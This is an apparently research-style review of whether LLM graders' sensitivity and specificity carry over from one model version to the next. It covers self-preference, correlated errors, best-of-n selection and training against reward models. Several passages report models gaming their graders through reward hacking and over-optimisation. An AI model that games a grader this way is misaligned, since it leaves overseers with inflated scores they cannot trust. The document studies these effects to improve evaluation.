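### Graders of harmful content

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses human labels instead of an answer key. The researchers tested four graders on whether outputs from Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and Qwen 3 32B were harmful. People rated about 6,600 outputs from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

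The comparison between models used 2,746 of the outputs, chosen so that half of those from each model were harmful in each of five test conditions. Because this share is the same for every model, a grader's accuracy can differ between models only if its error rates do.

In one condition, a grader called the HarmBench classifier correctly graded only 45% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, but up to 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. These accuracies correspond to Youden's J values of −0.10 and 0.16. Averaged over graders and conditions, outputs from the smaller models were slightly harder to grade. If the 2,746 outputs were spread evenly, each combination of model and condition had about 137, so the 13-point difference has a standard error of about six points. Because this difference was picked out from many, it is modest evidence that error rates differ between models. The low overall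 accuracy is better established, and it would have made these graders unsuitable for the Rogan–Gladen correction even if their error rates had been constant.

The choice of outputs limits what the audit shows about error rates in ordinary use. StrongREJECT, a fifth grader, first screened all the outputs, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. This left out most of the easy harmless cases, such as plain refusals. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 100 of 1,000 harmless outputs, and another grader rates as harmless 890 of the 900 unflagged ones but only 50 of the 100 flagged ones. That grader's specificity is 0.94 on all the harmless outputs but 0.50 on the labelled ones. The screening may also have removed more easy cases for one model than for another, so some of the difference between models could come from StrongREJECT.

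The paper's own figures also conflict. It gives the number of labelled outputs as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first is probably correct, because it is the sum of the 2,370 outputs the researchers labelled and the 4,272 they paid others to label. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts imply the reverse. The counts are more believable, since the paper reports elsewhere that the number of outputs falls as the harm rating rises. The comparison between models doesn't depend on these totals, because it uses the balanced subset.

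### Favouritism and merit

A language model may give an output a higher grade because it or a related model wrote it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models rated their own texts above texts that human annotators considered equally good. The effect was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing.

A grader can pass more of its own outputs than another model's without being biased. Suppose it passes 80% of its own and 60% of the other model's. If its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.80 for both, those pass rates imply accuracies of 0.86 and 0.57, and this difference in accuracy explains the whole gap. Favouritism means that the grader's sensitivity or specificity changes with the author, so it treats outputs with the same human label differently depending on which model wrote them. Studies that compare only pass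 rates or average scores cannot detect this.

Researchers have tried to separate the two in several ways. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a grader gives its own outputs with the scores three other language models give them, which stand in for the truth. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with checkable answers. It found that stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but much of this preference was correct because their answers were better. Models still favoured their own wrong answers, mainly on questions they were bad at answering. This happened less when the grader reasoned at length before giving its verdict.

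*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used 12 language models both to produce outputs and to grade them. The outputs were programs for LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, and answers to IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions such as "no commas". Software determined whether each output met each requirement. The researchers then measured how often a grader passed requirements that a given model's outputs had failed, which is very close to 1 minus the grader's specificity for that model. The table shows this rate for the grader's own outputs divided by its average rate for models from other families.

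| Grader | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 1.3 |

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 had a very high ratio on LiveCodeBench, but it was also the most accurate grader there, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A grader can have a high ratio because it passes very few of other models' failures. If it passed 2% of those, a ratio of 20 would mean it passed 40% of its own failures, so its specificity would be 0.98 on other models' outputs and 0.60 on its own. On IFEval, most ratios were slightly above 1, but only two of the twelve were clearly above it. The researchers found similar results for models from the grader's own family.

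Some of GPT-5's ratio probably reflects how hard its errors are to detect. A strong coding model fails mostly on hard problems, where any grader would struggle to see the fault, while weaker models also make obvious mistakes. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains when they control for difficulty, but the ratios in the table include both effects. Whatever the cause, specificity differs between models, so reusing error rates would mislead an evaluator.

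Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for difficulty by keeping the question the same. They took questions that the grader had answered wrongly or less well than a reference model. They measured how likely the grader was to vote for its own answer over the reference model's, then replaced its answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and measured again. If the grader favours itself, it should vote for its own bad answer more often than for the other model's.

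Over 37,448 comparisons, graders' votes for other models' bad answers accounted for about 90% of what earlier methods had counted as self-preference. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, five of the eleven graders showed no excess preference for their own wrong answers. But on one general-knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 65% chance of winning, 23 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers to the same questions. GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior news summaries over its own. For the subjective tasks, language models supplied the preferences treated as true.

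This finding weakens the claim of favouritism, but it does little to support reusing error rates. It suggests that a grader accepts wrong answers, whoever wrote them, largely because it can't answer the question itself. If so, even an impartial grader's specificity can differ between two models that fail on different questions. Roytburg and colleagues could not observe this difference because they deliberately compared answers to the same questions.

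Hiding the author's identity from the grader removes one possible cause. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, so that writing style could not reveal the author. With authorship hidden, self-preference disappeared and a small effect in the opposite direction remained. Among selections of equal quality, the label "own" raised scores and the label "other" lowered them, even when the labels were false. Evaluators should therefore remove model names from whatever the grader reads, which takes almost no effort. The grader may still respond to style in ordinary text. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites evidence that language models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work in which graders' preference extended beyond their own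 outputs to models that behaved like them.

### When the grader is related to both models

Many developers grade their models with another of their own models. If the predecessor and successor both belong to the grader's family, the grader's preference for that family may raise both pass rates by a similar amount, and the error rates measured on the predecessor already include this effect. The risk that those error rates won't carry over is greater when one of the two models is itself the grader.

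Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 on all outputs, but a specificity of 0.70 on its own outputs and 0.80 on other models' outputs, and that it passes 76% of the successor's outputs. If the predecessor is the grader, the old labels on its own outputs give a specificity of 0.70 and an estimated accuracy of 0.77 for the successor, when the true accuracy is 0.80. If the successor grades itself using error rates measured on the predecessor's outputs, the estimated accuracy is 0.80 and the true accuracy is 0.77. A grader that is neither model would avoid both errors.

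A panel of graders from different families also helps. In the IFEval tests, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five graders was at least as accurate as its members and less biased towards their outputs, although some bias remained. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. The reference there was a majority vote of five language models, so the 10-point figure does not measure disagreement with doctors.

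Collot and colleagues state that their analysis assumes stable error rates. In their simulation of 100,000 scenarios, each grader has one sensitivity and one specificity for all five models that it compares. They name self-preference and family preference as reasons this assumption could fail, and say that a good labelled set must include outputs from several models to reveal such biases. Their paper is therefore not evidence on whether error rates differ across models, though Fiedler describes it as a study of graders' error rates across assistant models.

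Graders can also perform differently on different texts even when they have no tie to the author. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared language-model graders with human annotators on 20 datasets in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* and found that the graders agreed with humans more closely on human-written text than on machine-written text. The two kinds of text came from different datasets and tasks, so the task might explain the difference. The task does affect how graders rank against one another. Norman and colleagues ranked Llama 3.3 70B fifth of 21 graders on one benchmark and twentieth on another.

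### The same test on different patients

Medicine has been carrying error rates from one group to another for much longer. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* tells clinicians to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable "for all intents and purposes", unlike predictive values, but adds in brackets that they can also vary with study design and population.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* explains how this happens. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and doctors diagnose them when some measurement crosses a threshold. If a population becomes healthier, fewer people cross the threshold, and those who do tend to be milder cases that a test misses more easily, so sensitivity falls. Specificity rises because more of the healthy people are far from the threshold. In the paper's model, which moves the average of the measurement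 and keeps the threshold fixed, sensitivity and specificity vary by 30%. The likelihood ratios, which show how much a test result should change the odds of disease, vary tenfold. The variation for a real test could be smaller or larger.

The paper also describes a "referral filter", in which hospital specialists see patients whom other doctors already suspect of having a disease. A test developed on those patients typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity when family doctors use it for screening. StrongREJECT acted as a similar filter in the harmfulness audit, because people labelled only outputs that it had already flagged as suspicious.

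The spectrum effect applies to grading if being right is a matter of degree. Suppose output quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and humans call an output right when its quality is above zero. The grader estimates quality with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5, and passes any output it estimates to be above zero. It is equally likely to pass two outputs of equal quality, whichever model wrote them.

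| | Predecessor | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Pass rate | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The successor's right outputs are more clearly right, so the grader's sensitivity rises. The successor's wrong outputs are more often near misses, so specificity falls. An evaluator who applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with the predecessor's error rates would estimate the successor's accuracy at 0.89, nine points too high. Reusing the predecessor's predictive values would give 0.69, eleven points too low. Both sets of old rates give wrong estimates in this example only because the successor is better. The effect would be weaker for tasks where outputs are plainly right or wrong, such as questions whose answer is one number.

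### Successive versions of one model

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, comes closest to studying true successors. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems in which automated tests decide whether a model's patch (its change to the code) is acceptable. The models included Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as well as GPT-5. Four maintainers of the software projects reviewed the patches without knowing which model had written them, and decided whether they would merge them into the project's code.

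Maintainers would have merged only about a third to a half of the patches that passed the tests. They reviewed nearly all the passed patches but only 31 failed ones, so the study measures the predictive value of a pass much better than sensitivity or specificity. METR's main analysis assumes that the tests never fail a patch that maintainers would merge. The 31 failed patches covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found valid patches for only one of those problems, but METR had not chosen the 31 patches at random.

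With that assumption, the published counts allow a rough estimate of the tests' specificity for the oldest and newest Claude models. The study covered 95 problems. The ranges below assume that maintainers would merge between a third and a half of each model's passed patches.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the tests | 30 | 63 |
| Patches maintainers would merge | 10–15 | 21–32 |
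| Patches they would not merge | 80–85 | 63–74 |
| Specificity of the tests | 0.76–0.81 | 0.43–0.50 |

The tests stayed the same, but their specificity seems to have fallen by at least a quarter. An evaluator who reused the specificity measured on the older model would have estimated that maintainers would merge 56–59% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches, when the true figure was between 22% and 33%. Reusing the older model's predictive value would have given an estimate within the 22–33% range. In this case, assuming constant predictive values would have been much less harmful than assuming constant error rates.

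Noise in the human decisions accounts for some of the fall. When METR gave maintainers human-written patches that the projects had already merged, the maintainers accepted only 68%. If they also rejected 32% of the models' good patches, the specificities would be 0.81–0.89 for the older model and 0.50–0.66 for the newer one, which is a smaller but still large fall.

Maintainers also applied a broader standard than the tests did. They rejected many patches for poor style or for not following the project's conventions, which automated tests do not check. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the pass rate among maintainers hardly rose, but many rejections were now for code quality alone rather than for failing the tests. The tests passed these patches, so their specificity fell. The drop might be smaller if evaluators wanted to know only whether the code worked.

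METR is cautious about trends in its own data. After adjusting for noise in human decisions, it found that the gap between the tests' pass rate and the maintainers' widened by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When it included only models that were state of the art at release, the gap widened by 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. But specificity can fall even if the gap stays the same. If the tests never fail a good patch, the gap equals (1 − θ)(1 − q0), where θ is the share of patches that are good and q0 is the specificity. With constant specificity, the gap should therefore shrink as models improve.

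None of these studies measured both sensitivity and specificity for a model and its direct successor. Fiedler measured both, but for two rival models of similar accuracy. METR followed successive versions, but reviewed too few failed patches to measure sensitivity. Error rates differed clearly between models in biology, in engineering and on LiveCodeBench, which is enough evidence to reject equal error rates as a general rule. The studies don't establish how much error rates usually differ from one version to the next, or how often the difference is small enough to ignore.

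Checking whether a grader's error rates differ between two models would take many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.80 to 0.75, researchers would need about 1,000 wrong outputs from each model. If the successor is right 80% of the time, that means labelling about 5,000 of its outputs. Researchers can do this easily when an answer key or a thorough test suite supplies the truth. It is much harder for the long, open-ended tasks where developers most depend on language models as graders.

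## Does a stronger or more heavily optimised successor change the grader's errors?

Evaluators could still reuse old error rates if they knew which kinds of improvement do not change those rates. The safest case is label shift, in which the only change is that the successor gets more questions right. Real improvements are seldom that simple. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, right answers may take forms that the answer key does not cover, the successor may make the same mistakes as the grader, and developers may have trained or selected it for outputs that the grader passes.

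### Errors that are harder to spot

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models answer 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and had each model grade the answers of all 15 without the answer key. For stronger graded models, sensitivity was slightly higher, approaching 1, but specificity was lower for nearly every grader. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B.

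The researchers measured specificity on questions that every model had answered wrongly at least once in 64 attempts, so the fall can't be explained mainly by stronger models failing on different questions. The errors themselves had changed. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and reasoned consistently from there. Specificity is an average over all these errors, so it can change when the mix of errors does.

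Reusing the old specificity after such a fall would substantially overstate the stronger model's accuracy. Suppose the grader's sensitivity is 0.95 on both models and the stronger model is right 80% of the time. The grader passes 93% of the stronger model's answers, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old specificity of 0.68 estimates that model's accuracy at 96%.

The old predictive values are not necessarily right either. The odds that a passed output is right are

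θ/(1 − θ) × q1/(1 − q0).

If sensitivity is constant, the odds that a passed output is right stay the same only when the share of wrong outputs that the grader passes, 1 − q0, grows by the same factor as the odds of a right answer. In Zhou and colleagues' example, that share grew by a factor of 2.6, from 0.32 to 0.83. The predictive value of a pass would have stayed constant if accuracy had risen from 0.50 to 0.72. If accuracy had risen to 0.80 instead, the old predictive values would have given an estimate of 0.70, ten points too low.

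Zhou and colleagues also measured accuracy among the answers that a grader passed. If the predictive value of a pass were the same for every model, discarding the failed answers would have closed nearly all of the accuracy gap between a weak model and a strong one. On the full data sets, it usually closed 30–50% of the gap. It closed more on one set of 181 fairly easy mathematics questions, where discarding the answers that GPT-4o failed cut the gap between two Gemma 2 models from 10.3 points to 2.5. So when errors only become subtler, the true value may well lie between the two corrected estimates.

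A grader's training data can also go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained graders to pick the right answer from a pair, using older, weaker models' answers to competition mathematics problems. Each pair came from a single model and contained exactly one right answer, so a change in the share of right answers could not affect the result. All nine combinations of base model and training method did worse on answers from newer, stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

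### Results in which stronger models are easier to grade

Singh and colleagues' data show that strong models' answers are not always harder to grade. Of the nine graders they trained on the newer models' answers, eight graded those answers more accurately than the older models' answers. Part of the loss of accuracy in the first experiment therefore came from a mismatch between the grader's training and the outputs. Retraining reduced the loss, but a retrained grader needs its own validation.

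Similarly, *A Coin Flip for Safety* audited harmfulness graders and found that smaller models' outputs were slightly harder to grade. Larger models may comply or refuse more clearly, but the graders performed close to chance, so this result is weak evidence of a trend.

*Judging the Judges* (2024) found that right answers are generally easier to grade than wrong ones. This is less reassuring than it looks, because a more accurate model gives more right answers, which can raise the grader's overall agreement with humans even while its specificity falls sharply. In the running example, agreement would rise from 0.86 to 0.90 if the successor's accuracy were 0.90 and the grader had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.40 on its answers.

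*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found a similar pattern when graders chose between two models' answers to mathematics questions. Their accuracy was sometimes close to 100% when the generally stronger model was right, but often below 20% when only the weaker model was right. A grader that tends to side with the stronger model will look reliable on most of a strong successor's outputs but miss the cases where the successor is wrong.

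The best evidence of carryover to a larger model comes from Landesberg and Narayan, whose score conversion, fitted on Llama 3.3 70B, passed its audit on the larger Llama 3.1 405B and on the 70B model with a different prompt. The conversion assumes stable predictive values, not stable error rates. But GPT-5 supplied the labels. Both Llama models also come from the same developer, so a successor trained in a new way would be a harder test.

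### Right answers in unexpected forms

Graders that compare an answer with a key rarely accept a wrong answer, but they can reject a right one written differently, such as "180 minutes" where the key has "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on mathematics answers. GPT-4o provided the reference labels, which agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,000 (kappa 0.93).

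More than 99% of the answers the checkers passed were right. Sensitivity was lower and fell as the answering model got stronger. For one widely used checker, it averaged 0.92 on two strong reasoning models, well below its level on weaker models. It dropped to 0.78 on the hardest of the four data sets and to below 0.6 on a set of general science questions. The researchers attribute the decline to complex questions that only advanced models solve and whose answers rules handle badly.

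If a grader rejects a larger share of a successor's correct answers than of its predecessor's, the successor looks worse than it is. Suppose a checker never passes a wrong answer, and its sensitivity is 0.98 on a predecessor with accuracy 0.50 and 0.92 on a successor with accuracy 0.80. It passes 74% of the successor's answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old sensitivity estimates the successor's accuracy at 0.75, and the old predictive values give 0.74. Both estimates are too low, so agreement between the two methods doesn't show that either the old sensitivity or the old predictive values still apply. Test suites that reject correct but unexpected programs cause the same kind of error.

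Graders without an answer key can also reject good answers to hard questions. Zhou and colleagues found that graders often solved the question themselves and compared their solution with the model's. Sensitivity fell as questions got harder, and in 39.1% of the wrongly failed answers to hard questions, the grader had made a mistake in its own solution. They also found that sensitivity rises with the model's strength when the questions are held fixed. In an ordinary evaluation, however, a stronger model also gets more of the hard questions right, which pulls sensitivity down. Overall sensitivity could therefore rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger.

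### Mistakes that the grader and the successor share

A grader is especially likely to miss an error that it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

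Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as graders, treating each one's answers as the answer key. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend using true labels to calibrate each grader separately for each model it grades.

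In an extreme case the ranking turns upside down. Suppose every question has two possible answers, the grader is right on 80% of them, and every successor is right on all of those and some of the rest. The grader agrees with a successor when both are right, which is 80% of the time, and when both are wrong, which is a share 1 − θ. The pass rate is therefore

p = 0.80 + (1 − θ).

A successor with accuracy 0.90 gets a pass rate of 0.90, but one with accuracy 0.95 gets only 0.85. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens when the successors are strictly better than the grader in this sense. Real models don't improve so uniformly. In the paper's experiment, grading ten leading models against Llama 3 70B's answers badly scrambled their ranking but did not fully reverse it.

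Kim and colleagues' graders became less sensitive to stronger models' right answers, while Zhou and colleagues' became more sensitive, probably because the graders saw different material. A model whose stored answer serves as the key can't revise that answer, but one that reads a full solution can recognise a better argument than its own. It can also be misled by a convincing wrong argument, which fits the steep fall in specificity.

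Graders that read free-text answers also tend to give higher scores to models similar to themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores that nine graders gave to 39 models with a measure of how alike grader and model were on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The correlation averaged 0.84. Controlling for accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B right on 71% of questions, compared with a multiple-choice accuracy of 41%, and Llama 3.1 70B right on 67%, compared with 51%. In the same study, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If that pattern holds, a fixed grader may share more of its errors with each new generation.

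Adding graders gives less protection than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine graders had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes they were worth was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.18.

All nine graders were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Choosing graders from different companies may not solve this, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that their errors were about as correlated as those of graders from the same company. A mixed panel can still reduce the separate problem of a grader preferring its own outputs.

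Fresh human labels correct the bias, but a grader that the successor has overtaken saves few of them. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a grader's agreement with the truth is no higher than the model's accuracy, its verdicts can at most double the value of a random sample of labels. The limit for any unbiased method is a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between verdict and label:

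ρ² = θ(1 − θ)J² / [p(1 − p)].

If the grader keeps the running example's error rates, the factor is 1.75 for a successor with accuracy 0.80 and 1.25 for one with accuracy 0.95. It is lower for the more accurate successor because there are fewer errors for the grader to find. Larger savings are possible when checking an output is much easier than producing it.

### Selection by the grader

The clearest reversal occurs when the grader is used to select which outputs are kept. In the first section, the predecessor had an accuracy of 0.60, and the grader had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 on its answers. In this example, the predecessor's developers now draw four independent answers to each question and keep one that the grader passes, or any one of the four if it passes none. All questions are assumed to be equally difficult.

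The grader fails a single answer with probability 0.38, so it fails all four with probability 0.38⁴, or about 0.02. The pass rate is therefore 0.98. The kept passes are an ordinary sample of the old passes, of which 87% were right, and the kept fails are an ordinary sample of the old fails, of which 16% were right. True accuracy is

0.98 × 0.87 + 0.02 × 0.16 = 0.86.

About 14.4% of the kept answers are wrong, but only 1.8% are both wrong and failed by the grader. Specificity among the kept answers is therefore 0.018/0.144, or 0.12, even though the grader would give each answer the same verdict as before. The table compares this system with a successor that reaches the same accuracy by getting more questions right.

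| | Selected from four answers | Gets more questions right |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Pass rate | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | above 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Estimate from the old error rates | 1.11 | 0.86 |
| Estimate from the old predictive values | 0.86 | 0.73 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction gives an impossible accuracy of 1.11 for the selected answers, while the old predictive values are exactly right. For the other successor, the old error rates are right and the old predictive values are 13 points too low. An evaluator who knows only that the new system is better has no basis for choosing between the two methods, so it helps to know how the developers improved it.

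Drawing more answers would bring the pass rate close to 1, but accuracy could not exceed 0.87, the share of passed answers that are correct. After a few draws, almost all of the apparent progress would come from the grader's mistakes.

Predictive values carry over less well when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the grader and the old table of 1,000 labelled outputs are unchanged, but the predecessor is right on 90% of the easy half of the questions and 30% of the hard half. After selection from four answers, the pass rate is 0.94 and true accuracy is 0.78, but the old predictive values give an estimate of 0.83. The estimate is too high because selection finds a passing answer to many hard questions, where only 66% of passes are right. Passes from hard questions made up a third of all passes before selection and nearly half afterwards. Evaluators could correct for this by using separate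 predictive values for easy and hard questions.

Selection has misled evaluators in practice. One attack tested in *A Coin Flip for Safety* generates many responses to a harmful request and keeps the one that a grader scores as most harmful. In one comparison, this attack ranked as the most effective by the graders' verdicts but the least effective after correction for false alarms. The share of "harmful" verdicts that humans confirmed therefore differed between attacks. The unequal-difficulty example suggests one possible reason, which is that a long search will mostly turn up false alarms if the model almost never complies with the request. This attack also altered the requests, so selection may not be the only cause.

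### Training against the grader

Developers also use graders in reinforcement learning, where they adjust a model to make its highly graded outputs more likely. A grader that scores outputs for this purpose is called a reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual objective as maximising the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point.

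For a grader that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the exact solution multiplies the odds of a pass on each question by e^(1/β) but doesn't change the mix of outputs among the passes or among the fails. In the running example with equally difficult questions, multiplying the odds by about 29 gives the same results as selecting from four answers. So in theory, training against a grader also sharply lowers its specificity but preserves its predictive values on each question.

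Actual training does not reach this solution exactly. It can make some passed outputs far more common than others, including kinds that the starting model almost never produced. If the grader wrongly passes one of those kinds, the predictive value of a pass also falls, and the old labels contain no examples that would reveal the error.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recounts a 2023 study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a reward model's scores can keep rising while performance as measured by a stronger reward model declines. This happened both in reinforcement learning and when they selected the best of several outputs. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that a model over-optimised against one type of reward model within 200 training steps. Updating the reward model restored its agreement with expert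 judgement, but over-optimisation recurred after every update.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an extreme example from legal reasoning. The training reward favoured surface features such as length, citations and legal language. This reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls, while the true reward stayed near zero. The grader was crude, so the result is weak evidence of how fast a careful one would fail. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors, cites a study of reward models that score each step of a solution. In that study, 43% of the reward gain disappeared when researchers rephrased the trained model's responses, so much of the gain depended on wording.

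A grader that does well on a labelled set may still fail when it is used in training. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based checker, then added a small language model to review the answers that the checker had failed, which raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then fine-tuned the small model to grade better. On labelled answers, its sensitivity rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and the answers it passed were more often correct, but the model trained with it reached only 55.6%. They found that graders fine-tuned in this way could be more vulnerable to exploitation during training than ordinary models. A grader that gave its verdict without written reasoning showed no such problem in their test.

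Some researchers treat the problem as covariate shift. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies importance weighting to the old preference labels and retrains the reward model at intervals, which improved results in summarisation and chat. The method requires the probability that the original model would write each labelled output. It also works with a series of small changes to one model, whose successive versions overlap much more in their outputs than two separate releases do.

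One precaution is to evaluate the successor with a second grader that developers did not use in training or selection. This works less well the more the two graders make the same mistakes. In the example with four answers, suppose the second grader also has sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80 on the predecessor. Its specificity on the kept answers is still 0.80 if its errors are independent of the first grader's, but only 0.12 if the two always agree. It would be about 0.54 if their verdicts on wrong answers had a correlation of 0.39, the average error correlation among the nine graders described earlier. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore recommends measuring shared errors on outputs that the optimised model can produce, instead of assuming that graders with different names or makers are independent.

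## What goes wrong when no condition holds, and how it can be detected

Suppose the successor's wrong outputs are much subtler than its predecessor's. The grader still passes 90% of right outputs, but it now rejects 50% of wrong ones, down from 80%. With a pass rate of 0.76, the pass-rate identity becomes 0.76 = 0.90θ + 0.50(1 − θ), so the successor's true accuracy is 0.65.

Every method of reusing the old labels then overstates the improvement. The old predictive values give an estimated pass rate of 0.70, the old average error gives 0.74, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 0.80, which is further from the true rate of 0.65 than the raw pass rate is. An evaluator who used the correction would report a gain of 20 percentage points over the predecessor's 0.60, when the real gain is 5 points.

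### The bias from borrowed error rates

Fiedler derives a formula for this error. Let q1, q0 and J be the predecessor's values, let θ be the successor's true accuracy, and let Δq1 and Δq0 be the successor's sensitivity and specificity minus the predecessor's. The successor's pass rate is

p = θ(q1 + Δq1) + (1 − θ)(1 − q0 − Δq0)
= [θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)] + θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0.

The part in square brackets is the pass rate that the successor would have had under the old error rates, and the Rogan–Gladen correction turns it into exactly θ. The correction also divides the remaining terms by J, so

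bias = [θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0] / J.

In the example, Δq1 is 0 and Δq0 is −0.30, so the bias is 0.35 × 0.30/0.70 = 0.15, which is the difference between 0.80 and 0.65. For Mistral Large's biology grades, the formula gives a bias of −46 points for Gemma 3, which is most of the error that reversed the comparison.

The successor's accuracy determines whether a change in the grader's sensitivity or an equal change in its specificity shifts the estimate more. If the successor is right 80% of the time and J is 0.70, a ten-point fall in sensitivity lowers the estimate by 11 points, while a ten-point fall in specificity raises it by only 3. Fiedler's conclusion that mismatched error rates do more harm when the model is more accurate holds for sensitivity but not for specificity, where changes do less harm as accuracy rises.

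If sensitivity and specificity both fall, their effects on the estimate partly cancel. If the grader is more lenient towards the successor, sensitivity rises and specificity falls, so the effects add up. When they shift by the same amount d in these opposite directions, the bias is d/J, whatever the successor's accuracy. For example, when J is 0.70, a five-point shift in both rates adds 7 points to the estimate, even though J is unchanged.

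### Rankings, trends and confidence intervals

If a grader's error rates are constant across models, evaluators can rank the models correctly without knowing those rates, as long as the grading is right-or-wrong and the grader is better than chance. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*. They also prove that it fails for scales with three or more grades, where the same grades can be consistent with opposite rankings unless evaluators know more about the grader's errors.

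If the grader's error rates differ between models, right-or-wrong grading can also rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose the successor's accuracy is 0.65 and the grader's specificity is still 0.80, but its sensitivity has dropped from 0.90 to 0.84. The successor's pass rate is then 0.616, slightly below the predecessor's 0.62. When J is 0.70, a true gain of five points raises the pass rate by only 3.5 points, so a fairly small drop in sensitivity can cancel it.

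Over several releases, the bias can look like steady progress. In the next table, the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for every release, and evaluators correct every pass rate with the error rates measured on the first release.

| Release | True accuracy | Specificity | Pass rate | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
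| 4 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

True accuracy has almost levelled off, but the corrected figure rises by about seven points per release. If the evaluators collected new labels for release 4 alone, they would report 0.65 after having reported 0.74, and might conclude that the model had got worse. A rule-based checker that rejects more correct answers with each release would instead make real progress look like a plateau.

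Confidence intervals don't warn of any of this. The 95% interval for the successor in the running example was 0.77 to 0.83, and the true accuracy of 0.65 is 12 points below it. The interval for the improvement is just as misleading. When both models share the same error rates, the estimated gain is (p_new − p_old)/J, and Fiedler gives its approximate variance as

Var(Ẑ_new − Ẑ_old)/(N·J²) + (p_new − p_old)²·[q0(1 − q0)/m0 + q1(1 − q1)/m1]/J⁴,

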